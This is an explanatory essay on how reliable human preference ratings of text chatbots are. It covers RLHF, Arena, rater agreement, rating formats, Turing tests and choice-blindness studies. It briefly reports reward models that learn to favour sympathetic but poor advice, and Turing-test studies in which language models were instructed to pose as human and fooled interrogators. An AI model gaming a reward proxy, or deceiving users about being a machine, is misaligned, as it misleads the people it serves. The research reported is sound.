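# How reliable human preference ratings of text-only chatbots are

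## Preference ratings and what it means for them to be reliable

A preference rating is a person's judgement that one chatbot reply or conversation is better than another, or a score they give to a single reply or conversation. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has quarrelled with her closest friend, has apologised twice by text, and has had no answer. Two replies appear side by side. One opens with "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful" and suggests that she send an apology. The other is drier and says that two apologies are probably enough, that a third might feel like pressure, and that she could leave it for a week. She reads both and clicks on the sympathetic one.

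That click shows that this person preferred one text to the other at that moment. Anything beyond that is inference. The click doesn't record her reason. She may have found the reply kinder or easier to read, or she may not have noticed that it told her to do what she had already done twice. It also doesn't show whether she would make the same choice tomorrow, or whether another reader would agree with her.

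In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two replies or conversations and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. The main alternative is a Likert rating, in which the person scores a named quality, such as warmth, on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. The same doubts about reliability apply to both methods, and they matter because developers and ranking sites rely heavily on the results.

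### What the ratings are for

Developers use preference ratings to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. Finally, the chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This last step relies on predicted preferences instead of new ratings from people. Lambert warns that this signal is at best a proxy for what developers want, so training can optimize for it too much. If the woman and many others like her overlook bad advice when it comes with sympathy, the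 reward model can learn to score such replies highly, and the chatbot can learn to produce them.

Public rankings also use these ratings. On Arena, a website where anyone can try out AI models, a user writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the leaderboard. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, so the votes can inform training as well as rankings. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the site told users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. This is the company's own claim, but it is plausible because developers can see how a model does on the site before they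 release it.

### Interactional qualities

Two replies can differ in correctness. If the woman had asked for the date of Easter next year, a calendar would settle which reply was right. Her actual message calls on interactional qualities, which are the ways a chatbot deals with the person, as distinct from whether its answers are correct. Warmth here would mean acknowledging that she is upset, and attentiveness would mean taking account of the two apologies she has already sent. A chatbot with some adaptability will stop giving advice if she writes back that she only wants to talk. Rapport builds up, or fails to, over several turns. Trustworthiness is harder to define, but a chatbot that admits it has heard only her side of the quarrel is more trustworthy than one that declares the friend to be in the wrong.

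Lambert gives an example in which these qualities vary widely while the substance barely changes. A user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests practising once, focusing on one or two main points, and resting. Hardly anything in either reply is true or false, but most readers would prefer one to the other.

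Developers now also separate preference from correctness when they train models. For tasks where a program can check the answer, such as much of mathematics, they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not need a person's opinion. Lambert describes preference training as dealing largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers therefore rely most on human ratings in the areas where the quality of those ratings is hardest to check.

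Ratings of warmth are hard to check because warmth, unlike a mathematics problem, seldom has an answer key. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, point out that researchers can't observe abstract concepts directly and have to infer them from things they can observe. People also dispute what such concepts mean, across cultures, languages and uses, and there is no universally agreed set of scores against which to check a new measurement. Social scientists have faced the same problem for decades with ideology and democracy. Wallach and colleagues recommend their solution, which is to separate the work of settling on an explicit definition that ties the concept to something observable from the work of building the instrument, which includes the question, the instructions and the choice of raters.

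Suppose a team defines a warm reply as one that names the user's distress before it offers advice. Two careful readers could then use that definition as a kind of answer key, but their marks would only show whether replies fit it. Someone who thinks warmth means not lecturing an upset person has no reason to accept those marks, and collecting more of them won't change that person's mind. Most preference ratings don't include a definition at all. The woman with the quarrel chose the "better" reply according to her own idea of what "better" meant.

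### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable to the degree that the same person, or another person, would give it again. Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the quality it is said to measure. Social scientists often speak of construct validity, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes as whether a survey or test captures the abstract concept it is meant to measure.

Whether a rating is valid depends on what it is said to measure. Barring a misclick, a click is almost by definition a valid record of which reply someone picked. It needs much more support as evidence that the chosen reply was warmer or more attentive, or that it benefited the user. Wallach and colleagues make a related point, that researchers who have validated an instrument in one context have to examine it again in the next.

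Without an answer key, researchers usually check reliability instead, meaning whether the labelling process gives consistent results. Artstein (2017) explains the reasoning in *Inter-annotator Agreement*. The usual method is to have several people label the same text, because one person labelling it twice might remember the earlier answer. They should work independently and from written guidelines, so that any agreement comes from a shared understanding of the task. Inconsistent labels mean that either some of the raters are wrong or the question does not suit the material. Consistency is necessary for labels to be correct, but it does not guarantee that they are.

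The two replies about the quarrel show how raters can agree and still be wrong. Suppose we ask ten people which reply is more attentive, and tell them that "attentive" means taking account of what the user wrote. All ten pick the sympathetic reply because its opening line sounds like someone who is listening, and they may well all pick it again next month. Yet the woman's message mentioned two apologies, and the sympathetic reply recommends an apology. Only the dry reply used what she had written, so all ten are wrong by the definition they were given. Artstein and Poesio (2008) make the general point in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Artstein (2012), in lecture slides, uses the example of a mercury thermometer that gives steady readings but may be badly calibrated.

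This happens in practice. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when research teams work to raise their agreement, as the field encourages them to do. Twelve of the researchers split into six pairs, each acting as a separate research group. They all scored chatbot replies to short dialogues on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, using five-point scales and the same one-line definitions. The partners scored 50 replies independently, met for half an hour to discuss the cases where they differed, then scored another round. The target was an average of 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. At the end, each pair wrote down its rules for other raters to follow.

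Groups 1 and 2, which rescored the same replies after each discussion until they agreed, both reached the target, but they used different criteria. For information content, Group 1 considered how specific a reply was, while Group 2 considered its length and whether its facts were right. For humanlikeness, Group 1 told raters to ignore whether the reply suited the conversation, while Group 2 asked whether a real person could have said it and took grammatical errors into account. As a result, agreement was higher within each group than between them. For the human-written replies that Lee and colleagues had mixed in, Group 1's average score for information content was 4.48 out of 5 and Group 2's was 3.23.

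The other four groups moved on to new replies after every discussion, and none reached the target. They also disagreed about what humanlikeness meant. Groups 3 and 6 judged it from the reply alone, so a reply that merely copied a line from the dialogue could score high, while Groups 4 and 5 marked such replies down. The larger version of BlenderBot 2, one of the chatbots tested, averaged 4.79 for humanlikeness in Group 6 and 2.42 in Group 4. The groups disagreed much less about appropriateness. All six took it to mean roughly that the reply made sense after what came before, and researchers who had never spoken to each other agreed on it fairly well.

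Lee and colleagues conclude that high agreement does not ensure validity, and warn other researchers not to treat agreement as a substitute for it. Their experiment shows that two teams can each report good agreement on "humanlikeness" while measuring different things. It does not show which group was right, since they had no true answer to compare with. Each group had only two people, and the chatbots date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores themselves are of historical interest. But the problem has little to do with the chatbots' age. It arises when people settle hard cases among themselves, and "warmth" or "rapport" seem to leave at least as much room for that as "humanlikeness" did.

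### Random error and shared bias

A rating can be wrong in two ways, which call for different remedies. Random error is the part of a rating that varies by chance, as when a rater is tired, skims one of the replies, presses the wrong button, or makes a close choice that could have gone the other way. These errors fall in both directions, so they tend to cancel out over many raters. Shared bias pushes raters' ratings in the same direction, so adding more raters does not cancel it out.

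Suppose one of two replies is better by some definition, and each rater, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of picking it. The majority among 101 such raters will pick the better reply about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose a shared bias, such as a preference for sympathetic openings, lowers each rater's chance of picking the better reply to 40 per cent. Adding raters then makes a mistake more likely. A single rater will pick the worse reply 60 per cent of the time, while the majority among 101 will pick it about 98 per cent of the time.

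Arena tells its users that the more they vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes. More votes do reduce random error, provided that voters judge independently. If voters share a bias, more votes make the result more stable but no less biased. Extra votes also don't make the leaderboard representative if the same kinds of people keep voting.

Measuring agreement between raters can reveal random error, which lowers agreement, but not shared bias, which can raise it. A study with a serious shared bias may therefore appear more reliable than a study without one. Detecting this bias requires evidence from outside the ratings. For instance, researchers can plant a known error in a reply and see whether raters catch it, or change a reply's style while keeping its content the same.

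Not every disagreement is an error of either sort. One person with a broken friendship wants comfort and another wants a plan, and each may judge the two replies well by their own standards. If half of all users prefer each reply, the even split is a fact about users, not noise around a hidden right answer. A single score for "better" cannot distinguish these differences in preference from carelessness.

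### Participants and onlookers

The woman who clicked was rating a reply to her own message, so she was a participant rater, someone who rates a conversation they took part in. Arena's voters are also participant raters, since they write the prompts. The researchers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues were onlooker raters, also called third-party annotators in the literature, who rate a transcript of someone else's conversation. *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) makes the same distinction for dialogues in which raters had more than text to judge from.

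A participant knows things that the transcript leaves out. A woman who tells a chatbot about a quarrel, for example, knows what she hoped to hear, how bad the quarrel was, and whether the reply made her feel better. She can therefore say whether she felt understood with more authority than any onlooker. But she is also in distress, and may be less likely than an onlooker to notice that a kind reply contains poor advice. An onlooker is more detached but has to guess how she felt, and tends to assume she felt as he would have.

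Onlookers' ratings are also easier to check than the participant's own. A researcher can show one transcript to fifty onlookers and measure how often they agree. The conversation had only one human participant, so nobody else can rate it as a participant to confirm or contradict her rating. The researcher can ask her again later, but by then she may remember her first answer, or a reply from the friend may have changed her opinion.

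## What a text conversation shows a rater and what it leaves out

A woman comparing two chatbot replies about her quarrel sees only their wording, length and layout, such as whether a reply opens with sympathy, runs to one paragraph or five, or puts its advice in bullet points. If she keeps chatting, she also learns how fast each chatbot answers and whether it is consistent between turns. For example, a chatbot that advised against a third apology might recommend one four messages later. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards gets all of this except the speed, unless the researchers recorded the response times.

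A rater has no voice, face or gesture to read, and hardly any history to go on. She doesn't know how the chatbot has treated other people or what instructions its developer gave it before the conversation. The chatbot, too, has only her text. It can't hear that she has been crying, so it can respond only to the distress she expresses in writing, and a reply that seems inattentive may have missed something that was never in her message.

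Raters can judge some interactional qualities from text better than others. Attentiveness is easier to judge because anyone can check a reply against the user's message. Adaptability is also visible in text, but only over several turns, and only if the user changes direction. Warmth and rapport are harder to judge. Between people, both depend a good deal on tone of voice, facial expression and timing. With only text to go on, a rater may infer warmth from an opening line or an emoji. Trustworthiness depends least on the channel, since the best evidence for it is a track record, which a single conversation doesn't supply in any medium.

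### How well people read tone in writing

In five experiments with human writers, Kruger and colleagues (2005, *Egocentrism over e-mail*) found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. The last two experiments suggested that the cause is egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective to take someone else's. A person who types "well, that went brilliantly" hears the sarcasm while typing it, but the reader has only the words.

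A user may assume that her message sounded as desperate as she felt, and mark a chatbot down for not noticing her desperation. She also has to imagine the reply's tone of voice. One rater may read a dry reply as brisk and another may read it as cold, so they may disagree about its warmth even if they hold the same standard.

*Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) tested how accurately people read emotions by voice, by sight, or by both. Participants estimated how strongly someone felt each of a list of emotions, and their error was the average gap between those estimates and the person's own ratings. In the first of five experiments, 300 people recruited online followed pairs of friends teasing each other. Those who only heard the friends had an average error of 2.57 points on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 2.71 for those who had sound and video and 2.74 for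 those who had silent video. In another experiment, 133 pairs of strangers talked in a lit room and in a dark one, and they read each other slightly better in the dark.

The last experiment comes closest to text. Kraus reused the recordings of the teasing friends and added a group who heard a monotone computer voice read a transcript, which kept the words but removed the variation in pitch, pace and volume. Lower scores were better, and the 406 participants scored 2.41 with the real voice alone, 2.54 with voice and video, 2.73 with silent video, and 2.97 with the computer voice. Hearing all the words without the speakers' delivery therefore led to worse scores than watching the video with no words.

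The advantage of voice alone over voice with video is disputed. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a published comment, reanalysed the five experiments and called this advantage too slight to matter in practice. In the last experiment it was 0.13 of a point. Kraus's own supplement reports that under a different measure of accuracy the advantage was no longer significant in three of the five experiments, although all five combined still favoured voice alone. The objection does not apply to the gap between the real voice and the computer voice, which is more than four times as large, at 0.56.

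Even so, a flat voice differs from text, because teasing in a monotone might sound hostile, while a reader can imagine a friendlier delivery. Kraus cites earlier work by Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) in which people who heard a speaker judged emotions more accurately than people who read a transcript. So words alone probably leave out a lot of information about what a human speaker feels. But someone rating a chatbot is usually judging how it treated her, and there is no self-report of the chatbot's feelings to check her ratings against.

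The communication researcher Joseph Walther was more optimistic about text. His social information processing theory, from the early 1990s, holds that people who can't see or hear each other put the missing social information into their wording and timing. Impressions form more slowly this way, but with enough messages people can become as close as they would in person. A few years later he added the hyperpersonal model to explain how people can feel closer over text than face to face. Writers choose what to reveal and have time to edit, while readers fill the gaps with flattering guesses. Each then responds to an idealised version of the other, which reinforces the idealisation.

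Walther's theories are about conversations between two people, so applying them to a person and a chatbot takes some guesswork. Under both theories, a rater is partly rating her own guesses about the chatbot, but the theories make different predictions about a short chat. According to the earlier theory, a rater who stops after ten minutes still has only a thin impression. The hyperpersonal model suggests her impression may already be too generous, particularly since a chatbot's replies are fluent from the start and never show impatience.

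### What people detect about a text partner

Turing tests let researchers check whether the impressions people form from text are right, because the researchers know which partner is human, whereas ratings of warmth have no correct answer to be checked against. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released as a preprint in 2025), an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then said which was human, how confident they were, and why. The 284 participants were psychology undergraduates and workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and they produced 1,023 usable games. The AI's messages arrived after a short delay that depended on their length, which disguised response time, one of the few cues other than wording.

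All the language models received brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot an easy case.

| AI system | Persona | Interrogator picked the real human |
|---|---|---|
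| GPT-4.5 | yes | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 64% |
| ELIZA | no | 77% |
| GPT-4o | no | 79% |

The two rows for GPT-4.5 matter most for preference ratings. Giving the same model a description of a character raised the share of games in which interrogators were wrong from 36 to 73 per cent. The personality that a reader senses in a chat can come from hidden instructions, so a rating of a chatbot's warmth is partly a rating of its instructions. Results also varied with the people judging. Undergraduates picked the real human over LLaMa with the persona in 55 per cent of games, while Prolific workers did so in 35 per cent.

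Interrogators mostly behaved as people do when they meet someone, making small talk in 61 per cent of games and asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, and Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of such experiences. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may just have been better at the game.

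Interrogators most often cited linguistic style, such as a typo, to explain their verdicts (27 per cent), followed by the flow of the exchange (23 per cent). Some could only say that it felt right. The most accurate verdicts were based on how directly a partner handled questions and on a partner not knowing something that an AI would know. Jones and Bergen's earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), found a similar reliance on manner, with 35 per cent of decisions based on style and 27 per cent on social and emotional traits. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who observed group discussions without taking part tried to tell AI-generated ones from human ones. Of their comments about what gave the AI away, 82.5 per cent mentioned style, above all tone.

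Interrogators given more time still often mistook language models for humans. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, both with the persona, but ELIZA only 17 per cent. In a small Finnish test, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges recorded their opinion repeatedly during each conversation. Of 178 assessments, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. By the end of the 36 games most judges had made up their minds but were hardly any more accurate, with 17 right and 16 wrong.

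The text of a conversation can contain clues to which participant is a machine that people don't pick up during a live chat. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human interrogators had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games, while GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89.4 per cent. The persona that fooled people hardly affected its accuracy.

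Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, looked more closely at what people miss, using single written answers instead of live chats. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5, and tried to tell which was which. A simple statistical model using twelve features of the text, such as length, typos and punctuation, separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93 per cent.

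People could tell AI answers from human ones better than chance with both models, but much less well with GPT-5. On a sensitivity measure where 0 means guessing, scores fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 for those asked to find the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 for those asked to find the human's. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, but GPT-5's differed in having denser punctuation and fewer typos, not in length. People still treated length as a sign of AI, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that they were using habits learned from older chatbots. Frequent chatbot users relied more on the right features when asked to find the AI's answer, which fits that explanation, although Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from chatbot experience. Length may still be a fair clue elsewhere. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI messages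 were on average more than three times as long as human ones.

In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues also had participants write down what had guided their choice, then compared this with the features that actually predicted it. For people trying to find GPT-5's answer, the features they named matched the ones they used no better than chance. People looking for the human answer did somewhat better. A rater who says she chose a reply because it was warmer may be right, but her explanation isn't strong evidence of why she chose it.

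Turing tests don't measure preference directly. Interrogators try to identify the machine, while someone rating chatbots knows that both are machines and chooses the one she prefers. But she works from the same kind of material, and she probably also judges by tone and style, as interrogators do. Length and layout can independently affect her preferences too.

### Whether a narrower channel makes ratings worse

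A reasonable argument against giving raters a voice to listen to is that text protects them from distractions. Kraus cites research in which people agree about a stranger's personality from a photograph of the face, with little evidence that they are right. Adding a face would bring this shared bias into the ratings, and an accent could do the same. When Kraus had strangers talk over Zoom with and without video, they reported paying less attention to what the other person was saying when they could see them, by more than six percentage points.

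The same experiment undercuts the argument, though. Greater attention to the voice accounted for the better accuracy without video, at least in an exploratory analysis based on what participants said they had attended to. Greater attention to the words did not account for it. Removing the picture seems to have helped because people could still listen to pitch and pace. Text removes those too, so Kraus's results support removing the face but not the voice.

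Part of Kraus's case for the voice is that people find it hard to mask, so it reveals their real feelings. But a chatbot's developer can choose a soothing voice, and it will sound just as soothing when it reads out advice that ignores everything the user said. Text seems the better medium for rating attentiveness, and probably adaptability, because the evidence is in the words and a rater can reread them. For warmth and rapport, the better medium depends on how people will use the chatbot. If they type to it, the rater has everything a user would have. If they talk to it, a text rating leaves out part of what they will experience, and the developer shouldn't assume that the winner in text will also win in speech.

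Comparing ratings of a chatbot's text and voice modes won't show whether the voice itself affects ratings unless the words are the same in both. People don't speak the way they type, and a developer may set a chatbot to give shorter answers aloud, so a difference in ratings could come from the words rather than the voice. A better test would show one set of replies to some raters and play the same replies to others, much as Kraus did with his transcript. It would need several voices, because a result from one voice might not apply to others.

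### What a short session can't show

Raters typically see one short session, so they can't judge qualities that take longer to appear, and adding a voice or a face wouldn't change that. HUMAINE, a large comparison of chatbots, uses brief text-only conversations of this kind. A woman whom the chatbot advises to leave a quarrel for a week can say after ten minutes whether she felt listened to, but not yet whether the advice was good. She also doesn't know whether the chatbot will remember the quarrel when she comes back, or whether the sympathy that comforted her today will irritate her by the tenth conversation.

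Even a user who comes back every day may not be learning about a single chatbot, because the company can replace the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5, the model that did best in the five-minute games, before Jones and Bergen could run their 15-minute test, so they had to use GPT-5 instead.

Collecting more short sessions doesn't solve this, because each rater still sees only one of them. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman on Monday to give her friend some space, and on Friday, though nothing has changed, tells her to turn up at the friend's door. One rater may find Monday's advice thoughtful and another may find Friday's encouraging. Both would then rate the chatbot well, and neither could notice that it had contradicted itself.

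## How ratings are collected, and whether a person repeats their own choice

The woman with the quarrel picked one of two replies, but a researcher could have asked for her opinion in other ways, and her answer would depend partly on how the researcher asked. It might also depend on the day, because people who see the same two replies twice don't always choose the same one.

### Four formats

In a Likert rating of a whole dialogue, an outside rater reads the transcript and a definition of a quality, such as how well the chatbot understood the user's feelings, then gives one number from 1 to 5. The chatbot's score is its average rating over many dialogues. Suppose that, over thirty messages, the chatbot sympathised at first but kept giving advice after the user said she only wanted to talk. The rater has to decide how much the later failure should count, and readers can't tell from the number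 what he decided.

In a Likert rating of each turn, a person scores each of the chatbot's replies separately, and the researcher averages the scores. The person doesn't have to weigh one part of the conversation against another. But averaging gives a reply to "hello" the same weight as a reply to bad news.

In pairwise comparison, a rater reads two dialogues side by side and picks the one that better fits the definition, or neither if he can't tell which does. The researcher then counts each chatbot's wins, ties and losses. The rater doesn't have to decide what deserves a 4 on a rating scale. But when users can talk about anything, he may have to compare a chatbot that discussed a quarrel with one that discussed football. Arena avoids this problem by sending the same prompt to both models.

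In the fourth format, he goes through the replies one at a time and answers yes-or-no questions about specific behaviours, such as whether the reply ignores what the user just said. The chatbot's score for each behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show it. He doesn't have to say how good a reply is, but the answers to some questions, such as "does it react appropriately to her emotions?", still depend partly on his opinion.

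### How the formats compared in ABC-Eval

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested all four formats on the same conversations and named their version of behaviour marking ABC-Eval. They chose their four chatbots in October 2021 (BlenderBot 2, an earlier Blender model adapted to avoid contradicting itself, Emora and BART-FiD-RAG), so the scores are out of date, but the comparison of formats is less dated.

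First, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with the chatbots, averaging about 30 messages each. They scored every conversation on eight qualities, including emotional understanding, relevance and overall quality, and compared each pair of conversations on the same qualities. Paid workers from the annotation company Surge HQ then rated the transcripts in all four formats. A second worker rated 100 of the conversations and 50 of the pairs again so that Finch and colleagues could measure agreement.

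They also measured predictive validity, meaning how well an onlooker's rating predicted the overall quality rating from the student who had taken part. Finally, they counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots showed a statistically significant difference under each format, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The table gives that count for emotional understanding, the quality closest to warmth.

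| Format | Agreement between two workers | Prediction of the student's rating | Pairings told apart on emotion, out of 6 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert, whole dialogue | 0.28 on average | intermediate | 3 | 2.8 minutes |
| Likert, each turn | similar to whole dialogue | intermediate | 1 | 19.9 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.30 on average | weakest | 0 | 4.4 minutes |
| Behaviour marking | higher for most behaviours | strongest | 3 for empathy, 5 for lack of empathy | 15.2 minutes |

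Both agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, averaged over the eight qualities. They come from *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), a follow-up by the same team. Workers agreed better on overall quality when they compared dialogues (0.47) than when they scored them (0.29), but slightly worse on emotional understanding (0.20 against 0.26). The follow-up also tried other groups of raters. The gaps between chatbots changed less from group to group with Likert ratings than with comparisons.

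Training may partly explain why workers agreed more when marking behaviours than when using the other formats. Before they could mark behaviours, workers practised on three specially written conversations, saw their mistakes explained, and had to pass the last one. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the other formats. In a small pilot, however, four raters agreed almost as well before weaker ones were removed (0.43) as after (0.45), so screening alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

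In the pilots, raters agreed more when they had fewer behaviours to watch for at once. When they watched for four to nine behaviours in one pass, agreement was 0.18, and they complained about the number of labels to keep track of. With at most four per pass, agreement rose to 0.49. Some of that rise came from a change of raters, but agreement among graduate-level raters alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

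Behaviour marking was also easier to do well with the early chatbots. They ignored the user in about 10 per cent of replies and contradicted common sense in 15 to 20 per cent. Yes-or-no marks suit errors this obvious, but they may separate two current chatbots less well if both nearly always respond to what the user wrote and differ mainly in how kindly they do it.

Researchers still mark behaviours one reply at a time. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people recorded whether each reply showed a given humanlike behaviour. They agreed more than chance would predict on every behaviour, but the percentage of matching marks was lowest for empathy and highest for explicit mentions of a relationship between the person and the AI. Likert ratings have not become much more consistent. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information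 Access* (2026) collected ratings of single replies and whole dialogues with chatbots that recommend things, and agreement averaged 0.436.

The main argument against behaviour marking is the time it takes. A single worker would need about 100 hours to mark 400 conversations with the final version of ABC-Eval, but about 19 hours to give each conversation a set of whole-dialogue scores. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, tried using ChatGPT to do the marking, but the version available then did not perform as well as human raters. The original study recommends whole-dialogue scores for overall quality, with behaviour marking added when researchers want to know what a chatbot does well or badly.

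### Scoring and comparing the same replies

Different workers used different formats in ABC-Eval, but in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), the same people used two of those formats on the same material. The material was 720 items from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released for training chatbots. Each item was a conversation with two possible next replies. On one occasion, 33 people from a graduate computer science course saw the replies separately and scored each from 1 to 5 for quality. On another, they saw both replies together and picked one or said they had no preference. Two people rated each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

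Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores, although developers often collect them for that reason. Two people gave the same verdict on 59 per cent of items when they compared the replies directly, and on 54 per cent when the verdict was calculated by subtracting one reply's score from the other's. The gap nearly disappeared after correction for chance agreement.

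People's scores for two replies agreed with their own direct choice between them on only 60 per cent of items. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, as when someone gave both replies a 4 but preferred one of them in the direct comparison. On 12 per cent of items, the scores favoured one reply and the person chose the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and comparing may measure different things. They may be right, since a person reading a reply alone may ask whether it is good enough, and notice that it is long-winded only when a shorter one is beside it. But the raters did the two tasks at different times and never repeated either one. We don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch between their scores and their comparisons came from the change of format.

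### Repeating a choice after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked some participants the same questions twice, in the same format. Its main study examined whether people like a chatbot to use personal details it has remembered. Participants compared pairs of replies by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They chose from five options, ranging from one reply being much better, through "about the same", to the other being much better. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

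| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Picking a reply by coin toss the second time would have repeated the first choice about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers had screened the pairs for substantial differences between the replies. Some people may have changed their minds for good reason, because a question that had mattered to them no longer did. The count also includes moves to "about the same" as failures to repeat the choice, so it overstates how often people switched from one reply to the other.

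The sample is far too small to fix these rates precisely. By a standard calculation, 51 out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 78 per cent, and the real uncertainty is greater because only ten people gave all the answers. The gap between slight and strong preferences could also be chance. If both were equally stable, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in six. It is plausible that people waver more over close calls, but 75 answers don't establish it.

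If a person's two clicks on the same pair match 68 per cent of the time, a simple model implies that about one click in five goes to the reply that the person doesn't usually prefer. The model assumes that each person has a settled favourite in every pair, and that each click misses it with probability *e*, independently of the last. Two clicks match if both hit or both miss the favourite, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². This equals 0.68 when *e* = 0.2. The same calculation gives about 29 per cent for slight preferences and 15 per cent for strong ones. The model ignores ties, and its assumption of a settled favourite is open to dispute.

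A smaller repeat test gave more consistent results, but it used a different question and a much shorter gap. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs twice, with left and right reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. Some people may have remembered their first rating, a risk Artstein warns of when one person labels the same text twice.

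The same eight people agreed with each other much less than with themselves. They repeated their own ratings most exactly on similarity of meaning, but agreed with each other least on it. Each person seems to have applied a fairly steady standard that the others didn't share.

### People who defend a choice they didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences by deceiving them. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. In the original experiments, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while looking at the other face. They noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of cases.

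Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and showed each of them 20 pairs of short AI replies from the Anthropic dataset. For each pair, they read the conversation and both replies side by side, then clicked on the better reply. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to write down their reason. For each person, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected, with no letter to identify it and without the other reply for comparison.

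People did not object in 91 per cent of these 200 swapped trials (95 per cent interval 86.2 to 94.2 per cent). The interval treats all the trials as independent, although each person supplied four, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. The reasons they gave for replies they had rejected were as long as their other reasons and took as long to write.

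One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this second reply for "specific and accurate information".

Not everyone was completely fooled. Some people wrote reasons that fitted their original choice better than the reply they were shown. Nine people who had raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, although being asked may have prompted some of them to suspect it. Wu also scored detection strictly, counting a swap as detected only if the person said that this was not the reply they had chosen. Complaining that the reply was poor did not count.

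### What the swaps prove about preferences

Wu takes the result as evidence that people form preferences about such replies when asked, rather than recalling stored ones, and that the way of asking helps shape those preferences. Wu draws this view from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which the deception had lasting effects. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to prefer it later, and people who had defended reversed versions of their political answers changed how they intended to vote. If the rating task itself shapes preferences, raters share a bias that adding more raters won't remove.

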